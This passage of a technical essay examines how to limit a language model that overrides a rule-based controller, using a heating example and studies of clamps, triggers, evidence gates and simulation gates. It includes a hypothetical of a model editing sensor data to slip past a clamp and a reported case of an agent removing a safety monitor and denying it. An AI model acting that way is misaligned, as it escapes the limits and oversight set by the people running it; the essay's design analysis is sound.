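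In the earlier office building example, it is 5 a.m., 0 °C outside and 20 °C inside, and the recommended water temperature is 55 °C. The model finds "closed tomorrow" in the log and sends 35 °C instead. If the entry is from the day before, the building is closed, but if it is a week old, people will arrive at nine. The table shows which setpoint reaches the boiler in each case under different limits on the model's authority.

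| Limit | Building closed | Building open, old log entry |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 °C | 35 °C |
| Clamp: at most 10 °C from the recommended action | 45 °C | 45 °C |
| Trigger: call the model only if the offices are more than 2 °C off target | 55 °C | 55 °C |
| Evidence gate: the log entry must be from the day before | 35 °C | 55 °C |
| Simulation gate: the offices must stay above 16 °C for four hours | 35 °C | 35 °C |

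The evidence gate works best here because the two mornings differ only in the date of the entry. The clamp shrinks the good and bad overrides equally, and the trigger prevents both. The simulation gate allows both because water at 35 °C would leave the offices at 18 °C, which is uncomfortable but within the limit.

Hardly any experiments have tested these limits on a model that overrides a rule in a closed loop. Most of the evidence comes from models that control a system alone, from parameter arrangements, or from single decisions.

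### Clamping the departure

A clamp works on the difference between the model's action and the rule's:

executed action = recommended action + clip(model's action − recommended action, −*c*, +*c*)

The clip function leaves the difference unchanged if it lies between −*c* and +*c*, and otherwise replaces it with the nearer limit. With *c* at 10 °C, the model's 35 °C becomes 45 °C. If the model writes 350 °C by mistake, the boiler receives 65 °C. Averaging the two actions also turns 35 °C into 45 °C, but it gives weaker protection because it turns 350 °C into 202.5 °C.

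A clamp blocks most of a large override even when the override is right. In the simplified building, holding the water at 35 °C during a closure cools the offices to 18 °C. With the 10 °C clamp, the formula responds to the cooling by raising its recommendation, and the permitted range rises with it. The water settles at about 48 °C and the offices at 19.3 °C, so the clamp prevents about two-thirds of the reduction in water temperature. A narrow clamp suits a model that makes small corrections to a decent rule. For rare events like Meehl's broken leg, the designer needs a wider clamp, perhaps available only when the model can provide evidence of the event.

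A limit can also depend on the state of the system. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (Sarkar, 2026) describes an insulin controller in which a language model proposes each dose without a recommendation from a rule. Software estimates how much insulin is still active in the patient's body and cuts any dose that would exceed the patient's limit. It also refuses extra insulin when glucose is fairly low and falling quickly, for example below 100 mg/dL and dropping by more than 2 mg/dL a minute. A patient at 95 mg/dL whose glucose falls by 2.5 mg/dL a minute would leave the target range in ten minutes, so a dose that is safe at 200 mg/dL could be dangerous for that patient. Sarkar describes the paper's results table as "synthesized from simulated clinical metrics", so it is not evidence that the limits work.

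### Limiting the pace

A rate limit caps how far the action may change from one step to the next, and a cooldown sets a minimum wait between changes. *SAIR* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) publishes a full set of both for a system that assigns computing resources to machine-learning services that process requests in several stages. GPT-5.1-mini chooses the changes every 30 seconds. No rule recommends an action, so the model acts alone within these limits.

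| What the model may change | Limit |
|---|---|
| Running copies of a stage, per decision | 2 |
| Processor capacity, per decision | Half a core |
| Memory, per decision | 256 MB |
| Share of a graphics processor, per decision | 20 percentage points |
| Total copies of each stage | 1 to 8 |
| Wait between increases | 60 seconds |
| Wait between reductions | 120 seconds |

If the model's chosen action would add three copies, the software adds only two. While a stage is in cooldown, the software leaves it unchanged. The list of permitted actions also limits removals to one copy at a time. A stage therefore needs at least three minutes to grow from one copy to eight, and at least twelve to shrink back to one. This makes sense if slow responses are worse than idle computers.

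Su and colleagues compared their system with four standard ways of assigning resources. In every test, its delays for the slowest 1% of requests were the shortest or tied for the shortest. They credit the limits with reducing the effect of some of the model's mistakes about which stage is causing a delay, but they never ran the system without the limits. When they replaced GPT-5.1-mini with Claude Haiku or Qwen-32B on one service, the actions after clamping were similar and the delays stayed within 5%. This doesn't show whether the models proposed similar actions or the limits made their actions similar.

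A rate limit doesn't bound how far the model can depart from the recommendation. At 5 °C per step, a model can move the water 20 °C away in an hour and keep going, so the designer also needs a clamp. Rate limits also make mistakes slower to correct. If the model discovers at 8:00 that the building is open, it needs another hour to return to the formula under the same limit.

One solution is to exempt returns to the recommended action from the rate limit and start the cooldown after each return, so that the rule keeps control for at least the dwell time before the next override. It also helps to have each override expire after, for example, fifteen minutes unless the model renews it. Then, if a call fails, the boiler goes back to the formula instead of staying at 35 °C.

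### A capped formula that beat a model

In the loneliness simulation in *Separating Diagnosis from Control*, a capped formula beat an uncapped model by 0.607 to 0.687, which is some evidence for small steps. The paper attributes the result partly to the cap, because the model's settings went back and forth while the formula's moved steadily.

But the cap can't explain the result. In a sensitivity test on two of the four simulated populations, caps of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.08 produced identical scores. The capped term controlled the intensity of social events, which the formula never changed because the conditions for doing so never arose. Only settings for home visits changed, and they moved in fixed steps.

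The formula could only make home visits more likely and extend them to more people, whereas the model could move both settings in either direction. In every run, the formula reached the most generous values for both settings before the end. It may therefore have done better simply by providing more visits. A fixed policy with the most generous settings from the first day would have tested this, but the study's fixed policy kept the starting values.

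To isolate a cap's effect, researchers would have to compare the same model's own choices with and without a cap on them. The experiment also used only one small model, Llama 3 8B, and 30 simulated residents, so researchers would have needed to repeat even that comparison in other settings.

### Calling the model when the rule is in trouble

A trigger limits when a model can override the rule. The model described earlier repairs 60% of the formula's failures but spoils 10% of its successes, so it loses a net 30 good mornings in 1,000 if it acts every day. If a trigger calls it on only 150 of those mornings, 60 of which would have been failures, the same rates give 36 repairs and 9 spoiled successes, a net gain of 27 good mornings. The trigger misses 40 of the 100 failures, but the formula would have failed on 40% of the mornings when the model acts, well above the break-even rate.

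In an early example from self-driving cars, *LLM-ASSIST* (Sharan, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2024) added GPT-3 to a rule-based planner but called it only when the planner's own scores fell below a threshold. The planner, PDM-Closed, had won a driving competition the year before. At each step, it generates 15 possible paths, tests them in a quick simulation that assumes other road users keep their present speed, and follows the one with the best score.

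In one version, GPT-3 received a driving planner's paths and scores and wrote its own path. In the other, it adjusted the planner's parameters, such as the gap to the car in front, and the planner computed the path. Both versions ran in closed-loop simulation on 1,114 traffic scenarios. The planner alone scored 92.51 out of 100. The score fell to 90.11 when GPT-3 wrote the path and rose to 93.05 when it adjusted the parameters.

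The first version is close to an override, and it did harm even though the trigger restricted it to difficult moments. But the trigger probably prevented much greater harm, because GPT-3 scored 18.08 when it planned every path by itself on a subset of 140 scenarios.

Even the gain from the parameters was small and took several attempts. With a single call to GPT-3 per step, the score was 92.52, almost the same as the planner's. With up to four calls, GPT-3 could propose another set of parameters if the last one did badly in the planner's simulation. Simply giving the planner more paths to search, 8,505 instead of 15, lowered its score to 77.78, apparently because more of them looked good only under the simulation's crude assumption about other traffic.

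GPT-3 is far behind current models, but researchers still use the idea of handing over control when the rule has no good options. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) combines the same rule-based planner with a reinforcement-learning policy, not a language model. The learned policy takes over only when all 15 of the planner's paths score zero, meaning each would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress. The system then simulates the learned policy's leading actions for one second and scores them before choosing one.

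| Simulated scenarios | Rule alone | Learned policy alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark | 92.1 | 67.2 | 92.5 |
| 1,000 chosen at random | 63.9 | 58.1 | 69.1 |
| 1,000 chosen for difficult interactions | 24.1 | 45.1 | 57.1 |

The hybrid gained least where the rule already scored well and most where it scored badly, as the break-even condition predicts. When the other cars drove very cautiously in the difficult scenarios, the learned policy alone scored higher than the hybrid, averaging 40.1 against 39.1, although this gap is smaller than the variation between training runs. The comparison also doesn't isolate the trigger's effect, because only the hybrid tests the learned policy's actions in simulation.

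These triggers work only if the rule's own scoring can detect the problem. PDM-Closed can detect that every path ends in a collision. The heating formula gives no such warning on the morning of the closure, and a simulation that assumes the building is open would give 55 °C a perfect score. For events that the rule doesn't account for, the trigger has to come from another source, such as a new log entry.

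### A trigger that left almost one choice

A trigger also determines which situations the model encounters, which can unintentionally narrow its choices. Qin, Wang and Shangguan (2026), in *CCA Reimagined*, found this when they used GPT-4o-mini to control internet traffic in a network simulator. A sender must decide how much data to have in transit at once, an amount called the congestion window. Too little wastes capacity, and too much creates queues. A standard rule called NewReno enlarges the window gradually and cuts it when data goes missing.

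In the first design, NewReno ran the connection until the delay exceeded 112 milliseconds, which was 70% of the delay at which data was first lost in a trial run. The system then requested a new window from the model if at least two seconds had passed since the last request. The model received recent figures for the window, the delay and the speed, but no recommended action.

The prompt allowed the model to increase the window, reduce it or leave it alone. In all four network conditions, it consistently reduced the window or left it alone, and every reduction was exactly 50%. Qin and colleagues explain that the model was called only when delays were high, so the figures almost always indicated congestion.

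This still worked well on a steady connection, where the average delay fell from about 126 to 93 milliseconds with almost no loss of speed. But a model that only ever halves the window or does nothing is close to a simple rule, so a script that halved the window whenever the delay passed 112 milliseconds might have done as well. The study didn't include such a script.

The 112-millisecond delay threshold also failed to transfer from the steady connection to one of the changing ones, which had about twice the capacity for its first 45 seconds. Delays on that connection rarely reached the threshold, so the system seldom called the model and the connection behaved much as it would have under NewReno.

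In a second design, the system called the model after every 800 confirmations of received data and after signs of mild data loss. The model now made increases as well as reductions. On the connection where the first trigger had rarely fired, delays fell by a further 12% to 15% and speed rose slightly. Qin and colleagues changed the prompt and the model's inputs at the same time, so the new trigger may account for only part of the improvement.

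If a trigger in the office building calls the model only when the offices are too cold, raising the water temperature will nearly always be the obvious answer. The model's logged overrides would then look biased towards heat, but the trigger might be the only cause. The trigger would also fail to call the model on a mild morning when the building is closed.

### Requiring evidence

An evidence gate lets an override take effect only if the model supplies evidence that software can check. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) tested one on single decisions, outside any feedback loop. Two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, reviewed proposed choices among seven options. Each task had a strict requirement and a goal to pursue among the options that met it. In one set of tasks, the policy had to be acceptable to one protected person, and the goal was to suit the whole group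 as well as possible. In the other, a portfolio of public projects had to stay within a budget and serve enough people from a protected group, and the goal was the greatest total benefit.

A proposal could be correct, violating (it broke the requirement), or compliant but suboptimal (it met the requirement, but a better option existed). Suppose the office building's pipes could freeze if the water is below 30 °C. On the morning of the closure, 35 °C might be correct, 20 °C would be violating, and the formula's 55 °C would be compliant but suboptimal.

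Ali applied two types of authority to the same reviews. Under broad authority, the reviewer's recommendation replaced the proposal whenever software could read it. Under the evidence gate, the recommendation replaced the proposal only if the review correctly showed that the proposal broke the requirement and the replacement met it. Software checked the figures in the review against the task data. Since the reviews were identical, any difference in the results came from the type of authority.

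The table gives the number of cases out of 96 in each cell.

| Task and reviewer | Correct proposals spoiled without the gate | Improvements blocked by the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Policies, Qwen | 85 | 2 |
| Policies, Mistral | 85 | 6 |
| Projects, Qwen | 57 | 49 |
| Projects, Mistral | 39 | 84 |

With the gate, the reviewers spoiled no correct proposals. This follows from the gate's definition, because it allows an override only when the proposal breaks a requirement, and a correct proposal breaks none. The experiment shows how much damage the reviewers would have done without the gate. When the proposal did break the requirement, the gate blocked only two successful repairs, both in one of the four comparisons.

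The gate's main drawback is that it stops reviewers from improving proposals that are compliant but suboptimal. Mistral could have improved 84 of 96 project portfolios to the best available option. On the policy tasks, the gate helps overall if more than 2% of compliant proposals are correct with Qwen as the reviewer, or more than 7% with Mistral. On the project tasks, the thresholds are 46% and 68%. A good rule would exceed all four thresholds, but they come from small models on artificial tasks and may be quite different in a control loop.

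Ali also had each model review proposals that another call to the same model had written for the policy tasks. With broad authority, Qwen corrected 2 proposals and spoiled 7 of the 8 that were already correct. With the gate, it corrected 1 and spoiled none. Mistral, with broad authority, spoiled all 4 of the proposals that were already correct but corrected 6 others, so broad authority did slightly better.

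This gate would block the most useful override in the office building. Water at 55 °C breaks no requirement when the building is closed, so there would never be a violation to prove. The designer has to decide which facts justify an exception, such as a closure notice from the day before, and write a check for each. That brings back some of the work the language model was supposed to save.

The check must also be independent of the model's judgment. Samani and Atkeson describe an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 judged plans for rearranging blocks. It accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans, which a gate should have blocked, and rejected 1 of 55 valid ones. A program that applied the rules of the task could check each plan exactly.

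Asking for more evidence doesn't necessarily help. When Ali had reviewers copy one more figure into their reports, 38 of Mistral's 288 answers no longer followed the specified format. For proposals that broke the requirement, all of Mistral's repairs had met it without the extra figure, but only 85% of its final choices did with it.

### Letting the reviewer keep the proposal

The reviewers in the first experiment always had to recommend an option. They could recommend the original proposal, but the form may have encouraged them to change something. Ali therefore repeated part of the experiment and let reviewers explicitly choose to retain the proposal, replace it, or escalate the case if they could not verify the comparison. The table shows the results under broad authority, with 48 proposals of each kind.

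| Proposal | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Kept all 48 | Replaced all 48 with worse options |
| Compliant but suboptimal | Kept all 48 | Improved 30 to the best option, but made 5 break the requirement |
| Violating | Made 27 meet the requirement, kept 19 | Made 47 meet the requirement |

On these tasks, the same change in the form raised the share of correct proposals that survived review by 81 percentage points with Qwen and lowered it by 10 with Mistral. Qwen became so cautious that it stopped making improvements and let many violations through, while Mistral replaced nearly every proposal. Neither model escalated a case.

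Adding the evidence gate made no difference to Qwen's results here. With Mistral, it protected all 48 correct proposals and prevented the 5 new violations, but it also blocked the 30 improvements. A "retain" option therefore can't replace a gate, and a designer who tests it with one model can't assume it will work with another.

### Simulating the consequences

A simulation gate tests an override before it takes effect. Rosenthal added one to the simulated distillation column described earlier, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose two setpoints every five minutes. For each new pair, software copied the column's current state and ran the copy 30 minutes ahead with the proposed setpoints. It then checked nine limits, including the purity of both products, the amount of liquid in the column and the range of the valves. If the copy broke any limit, the gate kept the last pair it had accepted.

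The gate worked well against the model's tendency to move setpoints to follow a drifting product. It reduced the error at both operating points where this happened.

| Operating point | Median error, without → with gate | 95th percentile, without → with gate |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom product drifts | 6.40 → 0.49 | 11.46 → 0.77 |
| Top product drifts | 2.41 → 0.51 | 9.48 → 0.60 |

With fixed setpoints, the controller below the model typically had an error of about 0.38, so the gate removed most, but not all, of the damage.

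The gate couldn't stop the drift from starting. Each early change was small, and the simulated column stayed within all nine limits for the full 30 minutes. The changes were dangerous as a sequence, but the gate tested one pair of setpoints at a time, as if the model would then leave them alone. By the time it blocked a proposal, the last accepted setpoints had already moved off specification, and the gate kept using them. None of the runs that Rosenthal checked returned to specification within the hour. In one round of tests, the gate even rejected some of the model's attempts to go back, although this didn't happen when Rosenthal repeated the tests.

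When a model can override a rule, the designer can avoid part of this problem by using the rule's recommended action as the fallback. That action doesn't depend on which overrides the gate has already accepted, though it still responds to their effects on the plant. A clamp around the recommended action would also limit how far a series of small changes could move the applied action away from it.

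The gate made the column unusable at another operating point, which had been one of the better-behaved ones without it. The operator wanted the top product to contain 99% light component, which was also the gate's upper limit. When the simulated column started up, the purity rose to about 99.05%, so the gate rejected the operator's own setpoints at the first decision. It had no earlier pair to fall back on, and all 50 runs ended there, before any disturbance had reached the column.

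The same clash between target and limit caused most of the gate's interventions elsewhere. Of the 590 interventions in 250 runs, 534 involved the 99% limit. In 221 interventions, the gate rejected the specified setpoints and replaced them with the same setpoints. In another 318, it replaced setpoints that departed from the specification with the specified ones, which often reduced the error. The remaining 51 ended the run. Counting blocked proposals would therefore greatly overstate the number of dangerous overrides the gate prevented.

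Rosenthal suggests setting the operating target slightly inside the safety limit. The overshoots were at most about 0.06 percentage points, so a small margin might be enough, but Rosenthal hasn't rerun the experiment with one.

The gate's copy of the column was exact because the column was itself a simulation. With a real column, errors in the model could make the gate pass harmful changes or block good ones. The gate's predictions also held feed conditions at their present values, so they couldn't account for a new disturbance.

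The simulation also has to be long enough to show the action's effect. Because the office building responds after a one-hour delay, a 30-minute simulation would predict the same office temperature for water at 5 °C as for water at 55 °C, and the gate would approve both. A longer simulation would show the difference, but it would depend more on forecasts of the weather, the occupants and the model's own later decisions.

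### Simplex and safety filters

Rosenthal places this gate in an older engineering tradition of using a simple, trusted mechanism to constrain a complex controller that is not fully trusted. In one example, the Simplex architecture, the complex controller normally runs the plant, but a monitor switches to a simpler, well-tested controller before the plant reaches a state from which that controller could not recover. A safety filter instead checks each action, letting safe ones through and replacing unsafe ones, usually with the nearest safe action.

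In both designs, the simple part overrides the complex one, which is the reverse of a language model overriding a rule. A Simplex system carries out the complex controller's action unless the monitor detects a danger, while a system with an evidence gate defaults to the rule's action and departs from it only if the model can justify an exception.

A safety filter doesn't stop overrides that are bad but not dangerous. When the model reads the old log entry and sends 35 °C to a full office, a filter with a 16 °C limit lets the override through every time. People are cold all morning even though the system worked as designed. Safety filters can limit how bad the worst case gets, but they don't make a model's overrides better than the rule's recommendations. They are most useful as a last check after a clamp or an evidence gate.

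A monitor that returns control from the model to the formula protects the offices only if it switches early enough. Suppose the model starts sending water at 5 °C at five o'clock, which will cool the offices to 15 °C an hour later. If the monitor waits until the thermometer falls below 16 °C at six, the water already sent will keep the offices at 15 °C until seven, whatever the formula does. The monitor therefore has to predict the temperature and switch before the cold water leaves the boiler room.

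The simple controller must also be ready to take over, without integral windup from the time it was overridden. The recommended action may itself fail the check, as the operator's setpoints did on the distillation column. The designer then needs a third option, such as holding a previously tested setpoint and calling an operator, because a gate that can only reject actions would leave the plant without one.

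## How should the model itself treat the recommendation?

Clamps and gates act on whatever the model proposes. A designer can also try to improve the proposals by telling the model whether to treat the recommended action as an instruction, as a default to depart from only for a specific reason, or as one piece of evidence among others.

### Instruction, default or evidence

A model that treats the recommended action as an instruction carries it out and reports any doubts to a person. This works well when the rule is good, because the model would have few mistakes to correct and many chances to replace a right action with a wrong one. The model can still read the log and warn the facility manager about a closure, but at five in the morning nobody may see the warning, and the empty building gets water at 55 °C. In InventoryBench, such a model would have ordered no strap tops while it waited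 for someone to write off the lost shipments.

A model that treats the recommended action as a default follows it unless it can name a fact that the rule leaves out and that changes the right action. This policy applies Meehl's broken-leg exception to every decision. Its weakness is that some exceptions have no single decisive fact. On the Friday after a public holiday, for example, the log may contain no closure notice, but the lack of meeting room bookings, canteen food orders and car park reservations may together suggest that the building will be mostly empty.

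Those signs count for more if the model treats everything it reads, including the recommendation, as evidence. Suppose the building is closed one day in 50, and each sign is six times as likely on a closed day as on an open one. One sign raises the chance of a closure from 2% to 11%, two raise it to 42%, and three raise it to 82%, just above the 80% at which sending 35 °C saved money on average in the earlier example.

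However, the calculation assumes that the signs are independent. Many people take that Friday off, which could produce all three signs even when the building is open. Three signs are then only slightly stronger evidence than one, and the model turns the heating down while some people are at work. The recommended action is not independent evidence either, because the rule computes it from figures that the model usually receives too. The recommendation can still mislead the model, as recommendations based on phantom stock did in InventoryBench.

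When a rule is good but has a few known blind spots, the best starting point is for the model to treat its recommendation as a default. The model can still weigh evidence, but only to decide whether an exceptional fact is true. If the model has only the rule's own inputs, it should usually treat the recommendation as an instruction. Treating the recommendation as mere evidence makes more sense when the rule is poor and the model has a record of doing better.

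### What developers ask of their models

*Claude's constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It generally favours good judgement over fixed rules. But Claude should also treat an operator much as an employee treats a fairly trusted employer, and follow an unusual instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it. *Claude's new constitution* explains that operators are the businesses that build on Anthropic's models, so the designer of the heating system would be one. Claude should have a strong default towards conventional, expected behaviour. If it disagrees, it should raise its concerns or decline to continue rather than take drastic action on its own.

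OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its GPT models, in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* asks for good judgement where instructions don't cover a case, along with faithfulness to human intent and oversight. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage on how these can conflict. A model that follows instructions only literally fails people in the cases they didn't anticipate, while one that privately decides what they "really" want replaces their judgement with its own. OpenAI wants the model to point out what the person may have overlooked and leave the decision to them. A heating supervisor can't consult the facility manager every fifteen minutes, so the manager has to make most of these decisions in advance.

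The new Spec's section on context also applies well to a building log. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that a model should weigh the value of earlier information against the risk that it is out of date, and shouldn't turn a one-off request into a lasting preference. An inferred preference must never outrank an explicit instruction of the same or higher authority. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent pays bills automatically but asks first when the bank details have changed. The agent pays by default and, when it has a specific reason to pause, consults a person instead of choosing another action itself.

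How the model treats the recommended action may depend on how the action reaches it. In the 2025 version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a developer's message carries authority, but a tool's output carries none unless a higher-level instruction delegates it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* add that a model may sometimes treat a relevant tool output as having implicit authority, if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. Mowshowitz finds the hierarchy of authority fundamentally unchanged in the new version.

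A tool result of "55 °C" is only information, as is an occupant's log entry that reads "set the water to 70". A developer's message that reads "send the formula's setpoint unless the log shows a closure" is an instruction. The designer should state in the prompt whether the recommendation is information or an instruction, because otherwise the model has to infer it from the format.

According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft code that Microsoft published for its own models in September 2026 puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. The designer of a feedback loop has to define what failing means, and a sensible definition is that the software sends the rule's recommended action and alerts a person.

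None of these texts specifies how far a model may depart from the recommended action in a control loop, or how often. They describe what developers want models to do, which can differ from what models actually do. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude in its constitution, and Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training.

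### Using authority and taking it

If the designer has allowed the model to depart from the recommendation by up to 20 °C, it is acting within its authority when it sends 35 °C, even if it is wrong about the closure.

Suppose instead that the clamp allows a departure of only 10 °C from the recommended setpoint, so the lowest setpoint the boiler will accept is 45 °C. If the model can edit the sensor data, it could change the room temperature from 20 °C to 22 °C. The formula would then recommend 45 °C, and the clamp would allow 35 °C. Every check would pass, and the building might save fuel, but the model would have taken authority that nobody gave it. Mowshowitz notes that the new Model Spec rules out getting around a restriction indirectly or by delegating the forbidden step. The model should send 45 °C and tell the facility manager why 35 °C would be better.

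OpenAI's 2025 version of the Spec required an agent and its user to agree on which goals the agent could pursue, which side effects were acceptable and when it had to stop for approval. If going beyond that agreement seemed to be in the user's interest, the agent could only notify the user and ask to expand it. Each agreement also needed a time limit, after which the agent had to stop until someone confirmed a new one. A designer could define a model's authority to override a recommendation in the same way.

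Models sometimes take authority they were not given. Constantin reports that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. This is a reason to keep the sensors, the log and the clamp's settings out of the model's reach, regardless of the prompt.

Under the new Spec, models should also treat the side effects of their actions as real unless someone explicitly tells them otherwise, even if a task looks like a simulation. This matters when testing overrides on a simulated building, because the test will give the wrong override rate if the model overrides more readily when it suspects that no one will get cold.

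### When following the rule harms someone

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested three small open models on 264 scenarios in which following a written rule harms an absent third party. In each, the rule requires approval before an action. The model can follow the rule and allow the harm, break the rule openly and prevent the harm, or take a neutral course, such as contacting the approver, which keeps the rule but comes too late to help. In a heating version, the rule might forbid water above 60 °C without the manager's approval, while a neighbour's pipes are about to freeze.

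OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B chose once without reasoning and once after reasoning at its default level. The table covers the 258 scenarios in which it gave a usable answer after reasoning.

| Choice | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the rule | 27 | 84 |
| Neutral course | 91 | 109 |
| Break the rule and prevent the loss | 140 | 65 |

Reasoning cut the protective departures by more than half. A separate judgement agreed with the reasoned choice in 25 of 31 decisive cases, so reasoning seems to have changed what the model judged to be right as well as what it chose.

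The model switched directly between following and breaking the rule in 44 scenarios, and 42 of those switches were towards following it. In the study's larger set of scenarios, where following the rule was almost always the less harmful choice, 74 of 76 direct switches were towards following it. Reasoning thus moved the model towards the written rule about equally often whether or not the rule protected anyone.

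Reblitz-Richardson measured the other two models differently, by comparing reasoning about the stakes with restating the situation. In OLMo-3-7B, reasoning lowered the probability of a protective departure by 7.6 percentage points and raised the probability of following the rule by 12.3 points. In Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the probability of a departure by 5.0 points, but that probability shifted to the neutral course rather than to following the rule.

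If a model in a control loop behaved like GPT-OSS-20B, asking it to think longer would prevent some good overrides as well as some bad ones, which would help when the rule is reliable but hurt when it isn't. A designer who tests longer reasoning should therefore count good overrides the model missed as well as harmful ones it made.

The study doesn't show how large this effect would be in a control loop, because the models made single choices from a fixed menu and the rule was a written procedure instead of a computed number. Two language models judged which choice was more harmful. Reblitz-Richardson also checked ten scenarios by hand and preferred the protective departure in nine.

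In these scenarios, the model also lacked the authority to break the rule, because that decision belonged to the approver. Under OpenAI's 2025 Spec, the model should ask for approval even when asking has drawbacks. A model with permission to override a heating formula already has the authority to do so, and reasoning may affect it differently.

### A sample instruction

Explicit instructions can change a model's behaviour a great deal. When Reblitz-Richardson used the system prompt to order five small models to take an action that broke a norm, their choices moved towards it by 50 to 62 percentage points. The incentives written into the scenarios had an effect of less than 3 points. A designer therefore has good reason to write out how the model should treat the recommendation. For the office building, the instruction might read:

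A formula recommends a water setpoint every fifteen minutes, using only the outdoor and room temperatures. It assumes that the sensors and heating equipment work normally, that the building opens at nine and that every room should be at 21 °C. The model should keep the recommended setpoint unless a current log entry shows that one of these assumptions is false, such as a closure notice for today, a sensor fault or a request from the facility manager for a different temperature. A cold or warm room is not a reason to override, because the formula already responds to it. When the model overrides, it should give a setpoint within the permitted range, the log entry and its date, the room temperature it expects in one hour, and an end time. It should judge errors against the facility manager's target, never against the setpoint in force. It should return to the formula's recommendation at the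 end time, or earlier if the log entry no longer applies or the room temperature is more than 1 °C from what it expected. If the evidence is unclear, it should keep the recommendation and notify the facility manager. If the permitted range is too narrow, it should use the nearest permitted setpoint and notify the facility manager. It should never change a reading, a log entry or the target to get a different recommendation.

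On the morning of the closure, the model would choose OVERRIDE with 35 °C and cite the previous day's entry. In the simplified building, it should predict that the offices will be at 18 °C by six. The override might end at seven the next morning, since the rooms need at least an hour to warm up before people arrive at nine. If the offices are still at 20 °C at six, either the model is wrong about the building or something else has gone wrong, and control returns to the formula.

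The instruction lists the formula's assumptions because a designer can't list every event. A note about plasterers who need 18 °C contradicts the assumption about room temperature, even though the prompt never mentions plasterers. The designer still has to set the permitted range.

No experiment has tested the whole instruction, and the evidence for its parts varies.

| Element | Status | Evidence so far |
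|---|---|---|
| The rule's assumptions and facts that break them | Tested only within a longer prompt | InventoryBench's prompt included both, but no test removed them to measure their effect |
| KEEP as an explicit choice | Tested on single decisions | A "retain" option protected correct proposals with Qwen but not with Mistral |
| What counts as an error | Tested in a closed loop | One added line stopped DeepSeek's setpoints from following the drifting column |
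| A reason with a dated log entry | Partly tested, on single decisions | Ali's gate worked because software checked the evidence; a reason that nobody checks is only plausible |
| Expected effect | Plausible | No direct test |
| When to return to the rule | Plausible | No direct test; a related condition in the HAProxy prompt may have encouraged models to restore faulty servers |
| Notifying a person instead of working around a limit | Plausible | Developers ask for it, but no test in a control loop |

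The expected effect is worth including even without a test, because software can compare it with the thermometer reading an hour later. Unlike a persuasive explanation, these comparisons give the facility manager a record of how well the model predicts the building's response.

The condition for returning to the rule needs the most care. Suppose the log contains a report that a pump rattles above 60 °C, and the model overrides a recommendation of 65 °C with 58 °C. The rattling stops because the water is cooler. If the model then returns to 65 °C because the pump is quiet, the rattling starts again. The override should last until someone records that the pump has been repaired, or until the override's end time, when a person can decide whether to renew it.
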